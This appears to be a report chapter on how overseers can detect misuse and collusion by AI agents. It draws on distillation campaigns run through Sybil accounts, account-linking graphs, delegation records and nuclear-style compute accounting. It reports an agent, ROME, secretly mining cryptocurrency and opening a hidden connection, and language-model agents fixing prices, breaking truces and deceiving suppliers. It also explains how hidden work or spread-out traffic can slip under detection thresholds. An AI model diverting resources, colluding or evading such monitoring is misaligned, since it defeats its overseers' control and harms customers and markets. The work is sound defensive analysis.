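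Many of the accounts came from commercial proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access to them. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it.

### Later accusations and the replies

In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run a larger campaign, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages only about 26 exchanges per account per day.

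Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers seven companies. It gives the volume of traffic for five of them.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
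| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

Of the other two companies, SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that it was set up to collect training data.

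In one ten-day period, Moonshot spread almost 300,000 requests across its 5,380 accounts, or about six per account per day. This is the compute equivalent of smurfing, and a limit on each account's usage would not have caught it.

The two figures for Alibaba also show how much such totals depend on which accounts an investigator has linked. The June figure averages 640,000 exchanges a day. To reach 151 million by the end of July, Alibaba would have needed at least 2.2 million a day after 5 June. Either its daily traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later attributed more of the earlier traffic to it.

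Other American organisations have made similar accusations. The Hacker News reports that Google disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning of its Gemini models through more than 100,000 prompts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, five of which Anthropic also accuses.

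Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when the Chinese newspaper Global Times covered the June accusation. The newspaper interviewed Tian Feng, a former research dean at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and said distillation is common throughout the industry (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Neither point is relevant to whether one party controlled the accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. Outsiders can't check the links it drew between accounts without its payment and traffic records, and the false-alarm rate of its method is unknown.

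In October Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. The reduction came at least partly from limiting what an account can take, much as AgentValve limits what fake agents can steal. It doesn't show whether Anthropic became better at finding the accounts.

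### Linking accounts through shared cards

An investigator can link accounts systematically by drawing a graph with two sides. One side has the accounts, and the other has the payment cards, access keys, devices and network addresses they use. A line connects each account to everything it has used, so two accounts that used the same card are two steps apart. Ahmad and Deodhar's graph of Indian bank accounts connected customers at the same address in this way.

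To find a group, the investigator marks one account and its cards, then marks every other account that used those cards, and continues until nothing new turns up. Everything marked forms a *connected group*, and its accounts are candidate Sybils.

Suppose there are five accounts and two cards. Card 1 has paid for accounts A, B and C. When it expired, C was switched to card 2, which also pays for D. E is paid for by bank transfer.

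| Account | Card 1 | Card 2 | Office network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | | |
| B | Yes | | |
| C | Yes | Yes | |
| D | | Yes | Yes |
| E | | | Yes |

Based on the cards alone, A, B, C and D form one group, and E is separate. A and D share no card, but C connects them. The method can therefore find an owner who changes cards, as long as at least one account has used both the old and new cards.

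The two-sided graph also saves work. If one card pays for 1,000 accounts, linking every pair of accounts directly would take 499,500 lines, but linking each account to the card takes only 1,000.

An owner can defeat the method by never using anything twice. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual cards, disposable email addresses and connections routed through ordinary homes, all of which help keep accounts from sharing attributes. The company that issued the virtual cards may still know who paid for them, just as a shared first funder may connect wallets on a blockchain, but an AI company has to ask the issuer for this information.

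A ban can also reveal that two groups of accounts are connected. When Anthropic banned the first pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. If one group's traffic stops and a similar amount soon starts from another group, the two probably serve the same customer, even if they share no card or address. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

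### How innocent accounts get pulled in

The last column of the table shows that D and E connect from the same office network. This adds E to the group, so all five accounts appear to have one owner. But the office may be a shared workspace where the owners of D and E rent desks and have never met. If so, one wrong link has also connected E to A, B and C, just as wrongly assigned change addresses merged Mt. Gox with Silk Road.

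Such errors multiply quickly. Suppose every account uses two network addresses, one at home and one at work, and three unrelated people share each address. Starting from one account, an investigator reaches four others, then eight more, then sixteen. If the links rarely overlap, ten steps lead to about 4,000 accounts, all with different owners. Groups of innocent accounts stay small only if each newly found account leads, on average, to fewer than one more.

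Investigators can reduce the problem by giving less weight to attributes that strangers often share. For any two accounts,

**odds of a common owner after a match = odds before × (chance that accounts with one owner match / chance that unrelated accounts match)**

Suppose the odds that two accounts have the same owner are 1 to 10,000 before any comparison. Suppose also that accounts with the same owner share a payment card 30% of the time, and unrelated accounts do so once in a million. A shared card then multiplies the odds by 300,000, to 30 to 1. If accounts with the same owner share a network half the time and unrelated accounts do so once in 1,000, a shared network alone multiplies the odds by only 500, to 1 to 20, which is far too low to justify a ban.

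When accounts share both a card and a network, multiplying the two factors is valid only if the matches are independent. They may not be, because a married couple or two employees of one company may share both for the same innocent reason.

Resellers can make separate customers look like one party. Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accounts were linked, because the same proxy service ran them, but an investigator who treated the pool as one party would have combined three competing companies. A legitimate business that rents out AI agents can create the same problem, because its agents may all share a payment card and an address while working for customers who don't know one another.

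According to Anthropic, proxy services open accounts with stolen cards. If the real cardholder pays for their own Claude account with the same card, the graph links the victim's account to the thieves' accounts.

### Delegation records

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if each agent carried proof of whom it works for. A *delegation record* is a signed statement of who the principal and agent are, what the agent may do and when its permission expires. For example, a company might allow its AI travel agent to spend up to $200 on hotel rooms until Friday evening.

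The company signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the agent changes $200 to $2,000, the check fails. If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, it signs another record, which can narrow the permission but not widen it. Whoever receives a request from the sub-agent can follow the signatures back to the company.

An overseer can then reconcile payments with authorisations. For each payment, the overseer looks for a record that covers the agent, the kind of purchase, the amount and the date, and deducts the payment from what is left of the limit. Suppose the travel agent makes five payments:

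| Day | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | $120 to a hotel | Authorised, $80 left |
| Thursday | $60 to a hotel | Authorised, $20 left |
| Thursday | $45 to a data seller | No permission to buy data |
| Friday noon | $30 to a hotel | $10 over the limit |
| Saturday | $15 to a hotel | Permission expired |

The agent had permission for only two of the five payments. The $45 payment might be a side payment to another agent, or the agent might have needed the data to compare hotels.

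An owner who can write an authorisation after the payment can make any payment match, so someone else should receive a copy beforehand. Even accurate records won't reveal a side payment that stays within the authorisation. If the travel agent pays $120 for an $80 room because the hotel's agent has promised it a favour, and $120 is within its limit, the payment still matches the authorisation.

Delegation records could also replace some of the investigation needed to link Sybil accounts, because 50 agents with the same named principal would be easy to group. The agents' owner could avoid this by recruiting 50 people to act as principals, much as launderers recruit money mules.

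### Know-your-agent pilots

Payment companies began testing such records in 2026. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two pilots. In one, an AI agent pays invoices between businesses. The billing company Billtrust uses a Visa protocol to recognise and authenticate the agent, and BILL, another financial software company, then completes the payment.

The other pilot comes closer to full reconciliation. Hyundai Card, a South Korean credit card company, gave an AI agent a digitally signed mandate to manage a euro account at Kinexys, JPMorgan's blockchain unit. When the agent asks to exchange currency, Kinexys verifies its identity and authority and compares the request with the mandate. A Kinexys agent then makes the trade, refers it to a person or refuses it. The check happens before any money moves, and the company that makes the trade did not write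 the mandate.

These tests are at an early stage. The Kinexys pilot has so far involved only two agents dealing with each other, and Daly doesn't report how many impostors or honest agents the checks turned away. Honest agents do need a way to identify themselves. Lev Brodsky, an executive at the payments company FinteqHub, told Daly that a 3 a.m. purchase from a cloud server looks like fraud to existing systems, though it is routine for an agent.

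Most banks still lack the information they need for reconciliation. A bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report on a debate at a payments conference in November. In the travel example, the bank would see five modest purchases totalling $270 and have no reason to question any of them.

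Six banks had already asked for a remedy in September, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). They want each AI shopping transaction to carry an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do. Banks have a financial interest in this record because it would help decide who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing. At the November conference, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions. The record would also help investigators look for collusion, but it would give banks much more information about their customers' private plans.

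### Stolen, lent and copied credentials

A delegation record is only as reliable as the credential behind it. If a thief steals an agent's key and stays within the agent's permissions, every payment matches an authorisation, and the record lists the victim as the principal. In one case from Anthropic's September report, criminals used a company's stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim may eventually notice the extra usage on its bill.

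Lending is harder to detect because the rightful holder has agreed to it. When a customer gives an AI agent a bank password, the bank's records show the right principal but no sign of the agent. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that four of the largest American banks turn away agents that arrive with a customer's login. JPMorgan also blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). Wells Fargo has told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026)). This helps to settle who pays, but it does not establish whether the customer or the agent acted.

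Lending can also hide many users behind one account, the reverse of a Sybil attack. The three US agencies report that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They advise AI companies to compare each subscription with its usage and to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. These checks make sense for human subscribers but would work less well for AI agents, since a single honest agent can work all night.

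A service can sometimes detect that two agents hold copies of one key if each signed request carries a number from a counter. Each number should appear only once. If both agents have reached request 57, each will number its next request 58, and the service can detect the duplicate. This works well against a thief, who can't see the original agent's count, but two colluding agents can agree on who uses which number. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it prevents copying.

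Even that doesn't stop an agent from passing on someone else's requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot took some of the questions customers had sent to its own model, Kimi, and forwarded them to Claude without telling the customers. DeepSeek did much the same. An agent with a valid delegation record could forward an accomplice's requests without handing over its key. The service would receive a correctly signed request from an authorised agent, and the accomplice would not appear in the record.

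## Nuclear material accounting applied to computing power

An agent that forwards an accomplice's requests uses more computing power than its own tasks require. An overseer could look for the excess by comparing what the agents used with what their work should have required. Both figures are inexact, so they will differ even when every agent is honest. Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty when a plant's measured plutonium doesn't match its records, and they have worked out how large a gap must be before it suggests more than measurement error. The idea that their method could apply to AI agents is an inference from that work.

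### The material balance

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that countries don't secretly divert material to weapons. It divides each plant into areas and draws up a balance for each one. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines *material unaccounted for*, or MUF, as

**MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

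This is an account's balance equation, rearranged to put the discrepancy on one side. If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 950 kg and ends with 245 kg, its MUF is 5 kg.

In a store of intact fuel rods, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because staff only have to count the rods. A plant that dissolves fuel in acid has to weigh and sample liquids and powders, so the IAEA expects some MUF there. MUF can even be negative, which means the plant seems to have gained material.

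Whether 5 kg matters depends on the errors in the four measurements. If these are independent, their standard deviations combine as

**σ = √(σ²opening + σ²receipts + σ²shipments + σ²closing)**

With errors of 1 kg on each stock and 6 kg each on receipts and shipments, σ is √74, or about 8.6 kg, so a MUF of 5 kg is within the expected measurement error. The IAEA publishes the relative error it expects for each type of plant: 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for extracting plutonium from spent fuel and 25% for separate waste stores.

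### How large a loss must be

Even when nothing is missing, the measured MUF varies around zero. If the errors follow a normal distribution, it will exceed 1.645σ in 5% of cases, so an inspector who accepts a 5% false alarm rate can set the alarm at 1.645σ.

Now suppose someone has taken an amount L. The measured MUF varies around L instead of zero. For it to exceed the alarm level 95% of the time, L has to be another 1.645σ above that level:

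**L = 1.645σ + 1.645σ = 3.29σ**

Smaller losses can also set off the alarm, but less reliably.

| True loss | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 1σ | 26% |
| 1.645σ | 50% |
| 2σ | 64% |
| 3.29σ | 95% |

Reducing false alarms requires a higher alarm threshold. The IAEA now gives 1% as an example of a suitable false-alarm rate, which raises the smallest loss that can be detected with 95% probability to 3.97σ.

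These thresholds are uncomfortably high at a big plant. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) cites an estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for Japan's Rokkasho plant. With an error of 1% and one balance a year, the plant could lose 246 kg of plutonium before inspectors could be 95% sure of detecting the loss. The IAEA's goal is to detect a loss of 8 kg, roughly enough for one bomb. Miller's figures imply a σ of about 75 kg, so a loss of 8 kg would raise an alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than if nothing were missing.

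Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, criticized the IAEA's approach. He notes that the agency apparently stopped using the 3.29σ standard, and suggests it may have done so to hide how poor the results were.

### Sudden and slow diversion

Inspectors can detect smaller losses by closing the balance more often. Miller's estimate implies that about 7,500 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a year, or 144 kg a week. If the error is 1% of that flow, σ for one week is 1.4 kg, and a loss of 4.7 kg is detectable. A thief who took 8 kg in one week would almost certainly set off the alarm.

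A thief could take 8 kg over a year by removing about 150 g a week, which a weekly test would almost never detect. Adding up the weekly gaps helps, but how much depends on the type of error. Random errors partly cancel, so over 52 weeks σ grows by a factor of √52, to about 10 kg, and a total loss of 34 kg becomes detectable. A systematic error, such as a scale that always reads 1% too high, grows 52-fold, and the detectable loss is back at about 246 kg. A slow thief can therefore take between 7 and 52 times as much as a sudden one before detection becomes reliable.

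Frequent tests also produce more false alarms, between two and three a year if each weekly test has a 5% false-alarm rate. A full stocktake at a large plant takes about a week, according to Lyman, so weekly balances have to rely on estimates of what is still in the pipes. Errors in those estimates would raise all the weekly thresholds.

### Tokai: a gap made mostly of bad estimates

In January 2003, the Japanese government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant, which had extracted 6.9 tonnes of plutonium since 1977, should have had another 206 kg, enough for about 25 bombs.

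The 206 kg was a *shipper-receiver difference*, the gap between what a sender declares and what the recipient measures. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod, so power stations calculate it from the reactor's operating history. The plant measures it only after dissolving the fuel. *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), traces the difference to inaccurate reactor calculations and to the plant's underestimate of how much plutonium stuck to discarded fuel casings. Some plutonium had also decayed in storage.

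In April 2003 the ministry cut the figure to 59 kg, blamed a computational error and ruled out theft, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). Lyman gives the breakdown of the other 147 kg: 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 29 kg had decayed into another element and 12 kg was in the casings. He questions how anyone could know these amounts so precisely. His objection is fair because measurements of waste are the least accurate. If the IAEA's 25% error figure for waste stores applies here, the 106 kg could easily be wrong by 26 kg.

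The IAEA "remains confident in its conclusion that no nuclear material has been diverted", according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had its own measurements and had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of the liquid waste. Even so, the gap had built up over 25 years before the government published a corrected figure.

Closing a gap in the accounts can also be expensive. At a fuel factory in Tokai, plutonium powder stuck to the equipment, and by 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for. The instruments for measuring the stuck powder had an error of about 15%, so the IAEA couldn't exclude a loss of 8 kg. Lyman reports that the operator spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment, and reduced the unaccounted-for amount to below 10 kg in 1996.

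### THORP: a real loss that staff took for an error

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the material really had gone missing. A pipe feeding one of the measuring tanks cracked, and acid containing dissolved fuel ran onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined cell. Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* puts the leak at 83,000 litres, containing 22 tonnes of uranium (early reports gave 19) and 160 kg of plutonium. None escaped the cell, and nobody was hurt.

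The plant processed fuel in campaigns and calculated a shipper-receiver difference for each. Differences of up to 0.45% were normal. Nuclear Engineering International gives the dates from the operator's inquiry:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2004 | The pipe may have begun to leak |
| August 2004 | The first affected campaign shows a difference of 0.59% |
| 15 January 2005 | The leak suddenly gets worse |
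| 17 March 2005 | The second campaign shows 3% |
| 14 April 2005 | The third campaign shows 9%, twenty times the normal limit |
| 19–20 April 2005 | The plant shuts down and a camera finds the liquid |

Accounting therefore gave a clear warning about eight months after the leak may have started. Staff then took almost five more weeks to act on it. An independent check confirmed the 3%, but staff believed a leak of this size was impossible and the calculation must be wrong.

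Faster signals of the leak were available. A sample from the cell floor in August 2004 contained 50 g of uranium per litre, but the result didn't reach the people who could have acted on it. The liquid-level gauge gave more than 100 spurious alarms between July 2004 and March 2005, and operators investigated only two, according to the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005). The control system had also recorded growing differences between the amount of liquid leaving one tank and the amount reaching the next, according to Burrows, Phillips and Milliken's *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (2006). Operators didn't routinely check those records, though the differences became noticeable only once the leak was large.

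The plant's owner had claimed in 2001 that near-real-time accounting was "fully operational" there, a claim Lyman calls a bluff. He also found no sign that European inspectors, who had access to the plant's data, noticed the leak any sooner.

### What inspectors add

A material balance relies on honest records, and an operator who wants to steal can falsify them. The IAEA glossary describes several ways to hide a theft. The operator can take a small amount, record the loss truthfully and let it pass as measurement error. The operator can also write the missing material off as waste or accidental loss, which brings material unaccounted for (MUF) back to zero. A third method is to empty some containers and leave the records unchanged.

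Inspectors can catch the last of these by measuring containers themselves. They can't measure all of them, so they take a random sample. To have a probability 1 − β of picking at least one tampered container, they need a sample of about

**n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

where N is the number of containers and D is the number a thief would have to empty. If a store has 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief needs four of them to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of picking at least one, inspectors have to measure 88.

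Seals save some of this work, because an intact seal is evidence that nobody has opened the container since the last measurement. Cameras record what happens between visits. Visits at random times, with little or no notice, stop an operator from preparing for them.

The IAEA also inspects several plants at once so that two colluding plants can't lend each other material and have the same plutonium counted twice. A marketplace that counts all its wallets at the same moment prevents the same trick with money.

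### Balancing chip-hours

For computing power, the natural unit is the chip-hour, one processor running for one hour. Chip-hours can't be stored, so the balance has no opening or closing stock:

**unexplained chip-hours = available − authorised work − idle time and downtime**

A fleet of 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. Suppose the overseer can account for them with an error of 1%, as at a plutonium plant. Then the standard deviation σ is 72,000 chip-hours and the alarm level is about 118,000. If the overseer finds 5.8 million chip-hours of authorised work and 1.3 million of idle time, the remaining 100,000 wouldn't raise an alarm. For a 95% chance of detection, hidden work has to reach 3.29 × 72,000, or about 237,000 chip-hours, which is equivalent to 329 chips running all month.

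An overseer can read computer meters daily without stopping the fleet, which makes sudden misuse much easier to find. The fleet runs 240,000 chip-hours a day, so at the same 1% error, the overseer can detect a loss of 7,900 in a day. Slow misuse is again harder to detect. Over the month, 43,000 chip-hours could disappear unnoticed if the errors are random, and 237,000 if they are systematic.

Assuming a 1% error is optimistic. The overseer can easily count the available chip-hours, but also has to estimate how many the authorised work should have taken, which varies a lot. In *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI) were busy 93.2% of the time on average with one training program and 45.2% with another. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) gave six AI-development tasks to the same model, GPT-6.1 Sol, with the same software. Some tasks kept four GPUs busy most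 of the time, others used them in short bursts, and one hardly used its single GPU. If the error in the overseer's estimate is 10% instead of 1%, the smallest detectable loss rises to 2.4 million chip-hours, a third of the fleet's available hours.

Idle time and failed jobs can hide diverted computing power, just as recorded waste can hide diverted nuclear material. If an agent reports hidden work as a crashed job, the hours are accounted for and there is no gap in the records.

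### Who controls each meter

The overseer can narrow the gap by comparing several records, as long as the agents can't alter all of them.

| Record | Who usually controls it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Power company or data centre | Hidden work that replaces authorised work |
| Chip utilisation | Cloud company, or whoever administers the machine | Extra work on a chip that already reads as busy |
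| Billed tokens | Company that sells access to the model | Whom the work was for |
| Assigned tasks | The agents' operator | Exaggerated reports by the agents |

An electricity meter is hard for an agent to tamper with, but it is an imprecise way to detect hidden work. If, for illustration, a chip draws 700 watts when busy and 100 when idle, and the fleet is busy 80% of the time, the chips use about 4.2 million kilowatt-hours a month. Running hidden work for 237,000 otherwise idle chip-hours would add 142,000 kilowatt-hours, or 3.4%. Electricity use would rise by about as much if the authorised work drew 725 watts per chip instead of 700. If the agent's work displaces authorised work, electricity use may not change at all, and the overseer would have to notice that the authorised work was taking longer.

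Utilisation figures can mislead too. The standard tool for Nvidia's chips counts a chip as in use whenever any program is running on it, however little of the chip the program uses. *RL-Scope* (2021) profiled a program that learns to play Go and found that the tool reported 100% utilisation while the chip was doing very little. An agent could run extra work on such a chip without changing the reading.

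### Random checks on chips

Surprise inspections may work better for compute than a balance does. Suppose 329 of the 10,000 chips are doing hidden work. By the sampling formula, an inspector who examines 91 random chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 329. If only 33 chips are doing hidden work, the inspector must examine about 870 for the same chance. The monthly balance would detect that smaller loss only about 9% of the time.

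An agent could spread the hidden work across every chip, using each for 47 minutes a day. But if the inspector also picks random times, about 90 checks are again enough to detect a loss of 237,000 chip-hours.

This assumes that the inspector can recognise hidden work, which is much harder than weighing a container. One approach is to rerun a sample of logged jobs and compare their results and running times with the log. Another is to use signals from the chip itself, the subject of *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026). The check also has to be a surprise, because an agent that detects an inspection starting could stop its hidden job within a second, far faster than anyone could return diverted plutonium.

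### Counting tokens

Most agents send requests to an AI company, which charges by the token, rather than running on chips their operator controls. Tokens can be counted, like fuel rods, so two records of the same requests should agree almost exactly.

A customer can audit the charges for visible text by splitting the requests and answers into tokens with the provider's own method and comparing the count with the invoice. Many models also produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for those tokens too. The customer can't recount them and has to rely on the provider's count.

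An overseer of agents has a different concern, which is whether the tokens served the assigned work. It helps to send all requests through a *gateway*, a program that logs each request before passing it on. The overseer then has three records to reconcile. Suppose they show the following for one agent in one month:

| Record | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Provider's invoice | 10.0 million |
| Gateway log | 9.2 million |
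| Expected for the assigned tasks | 9.0 million |

The difference of 800,000 between the invoice and the log is a balance gap. Some of it may come from failed requests that the software retried, or from a billing month that ends at a different hour. If those don't explain the gap, someone is probably using the agent's key without going through the gateway. The agent may have lent the key, or a thief may have copied it.

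The remaining 200,000 tokens are harder to judge, because the expected figure is only an estimate. Suppose the agent did 1,000 tasks that take 9,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3,000. If the tasks vary independently, σ for the total is √1,000 × 3,000, or about 95,000 tokens, so reliable detection requires an excess of about 312,000. An agent that spent 150 extra tokens per task on an accomplice's work would have about an even chance of escaping notice. A 5% error in the overseer's average would by itself shift the expected total by 450,000 tokens.

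### What exposed a mining agent

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, describes a real case of an agent diverting computing power. The researchers were training an agent called ROME by letting it attempt tasks with software tools. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations.

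The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular times, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their own training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had used GPUs meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. No task required either. The researchers then restricted the model more tightly, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

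The first warning came from network traffic, not from a gap in the computing balance. The firewall flagged the traffic without any estimate of how much computing power the training should have needed. Comparing two separate logs was still essential, because it connected the traffic to the agent. GPU use varies so much in training that a balance might well have missed the mining unless it took up a large share of the chips.

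Cryptocurrency mining also turns computing power into money. An investigator who finds the address that receives the coins can trace them like other cryptocurrency, but when an agent uses the chips to do a favour, there are no coins to trace.

A bill alone can reveal unexpected spending, but not an unrecorded flow of computing power. When two agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification, a $47,000 invoice alerted their operator, and the invoice was correct. A stolen access key also looks like unexpected spending to an owner who checks only the total. An owner who also logs requests can subtract the logged usage from the billed usage and find a true balance gap, possibly within a day.

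| Case | First clear signal | Balance gap? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokai | Plutonium calculated and measured | Yes | Mostly poor estimates, waste and decay |
| THORP | Fuel received and measured | Yes | Broken pipe |
| ROME | Firewall alert | No | Agent mining cryptocurrency |
| Two agents in a loop | $47,000 bill | No | Repeated requests for clarification |

The gap did not turn out to be a theft in either nuclear case, and the only deliberate diversion in the table was discovered another way. Four cases are too few to show how often that happens, but an overseer would be unwise to rely on a balance alone.

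### Favours within one fleet

If one agent does the work of another in the same fleet, the fleet's total computing use doesn't change. The overseer therefore needs to track each agent's use separately, which requires a separate access key for each.

Suppose agents A and B each do 1,000 of the tasks described above, and A secretly does 200,000 tokens' worth of B's work. A then uses 200,000 more tokens than its tasks should need, and B uses 200,000 fewer. Each is about 2.1σ from its expected usage, which is suspicious but not conclusive. Their usage differs by 400,000 tokens, and σ for that difference is about 134,000. The difference is therefore about 3σ, which is stronger evidence than either agent's usage alone.

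This works only if the overseer already has a reason to compare A with B. A fleet of 300 agents has 44,850 pairs, and about 130 of them would differ by that much by chance. An overseer could instead start with pairs that approve each other's work or exchange many messages, and then check whether one agent's excess matches the other's shortfall.

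## Experiments with colluding language-model agents

Two agents need hardly any extra computing power to agree on a price, whereas an agent that does an accomplice's work uses more. Language-model agents have reached such price agreements in simulated markets. No published study seems to have tested whether tracing payments or computing power would have exposed them. But reports of the experiments describe what the agents could send one another, so we can work out what an overseer with the ledgers would have found.

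### Two sellers that never communicate

The simplest experiments involve two sellers that exchange no messages. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) repeats a design by Fish and colleagues in which each seller is an agent that sets a price, sees the results, writes notes for itself and sets the next price. The agents affect each other only through their prices. In the original study, agents based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions raised or lowered their prices.

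*Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested a newer model, GPT-6-Luna, in the same market. The competitive price, at which neither seller can gain by changing its price alone, was $1.47. A single owner of both firms would have charged $1.93. The researchers called a market collusive once both sellers had twice charged between $1.70 and about $2.32. Three of the five markets met this definition, after 13, 21 and 23 rounds. In the other two, prices stayed above the single-owner price, so customers were no better off.

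Neither a balance test nor a flow test would detect this collusion, because the agents make no side payments. The evidence is in the prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) treats prices as converged when they stay within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive rounds. An overseer could apply that rule to a real market, but would also need an estimate of the competitive price, because honest competitors' prices converge too, at a lower level.

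### Sellers that can send messages

In a double auction, buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that sellers colluded more when they could message one another, and that GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight could curb collusion, but sellers who were also under urgent pressure sometimes kept coordinating prices.

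Sellers that colluded more often earned less overall. An investigator who looked for unusually profitable sellers would therefore have missed many of the colluders.

Matching prices can mislead an investigator too. *Sticky Collusion* includes a small test of a double auction with five buyers and five sellers, in which all the sellers asked the same price every hour. Yet only one session traded well above the competitive price of $90, at $97.13. The others traded between $86.68 and $90.50.

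### Price-fixing among vending machines

Unlike the agents in these markets, those in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, could pay one another for cooperating. The company's *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the basic game, in which each model starts with $500 and tries to earn as much as possible from a vending machine over a simulated year. In the "arena" version, several models run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, they can email one another, trade goods and send money.

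The agents used email to fix prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the company's other business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. In five arena games, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

The agreements didn't always last. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch article, describes a game in which three models all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, GPT broke two and Kimi one.

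None of these accounts mentions a payment for keeping prices up, though they summarise very long games and could have left one out. Futurism does report that Claude Opus 4.6 joined a cartel that sold water at $3, and also sold stock at a markup to rivals that badly needed it. A search for oddly priced trades between competitors might flag those sales, but Opus 4.6 seems to have been exploiting a shortage rather than collecting compensation the way the citric acid producers did.

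In September's arena games, the newer models Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 did not collude, but they did deceive suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A supplier could detect both by reconciling deliveries with payments. The same check would not detect an agreement to charge $2.15, because every sale under it is real and every customer pays the recorded price.

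### Collective fraud

*When AI Agents Collude Online* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, introduces a benchmark in which money matters more. The benchmark covers 28 types of online fraud, such as fake investments and prizes. Ten malicious agents and 100 ordinary ones share a simulated social network. The malicious agents know who their accomplices are and have instructions to get as many users as possible to send them money. They post offers, support one another's posts in the comments, then ask for payment in private chats.

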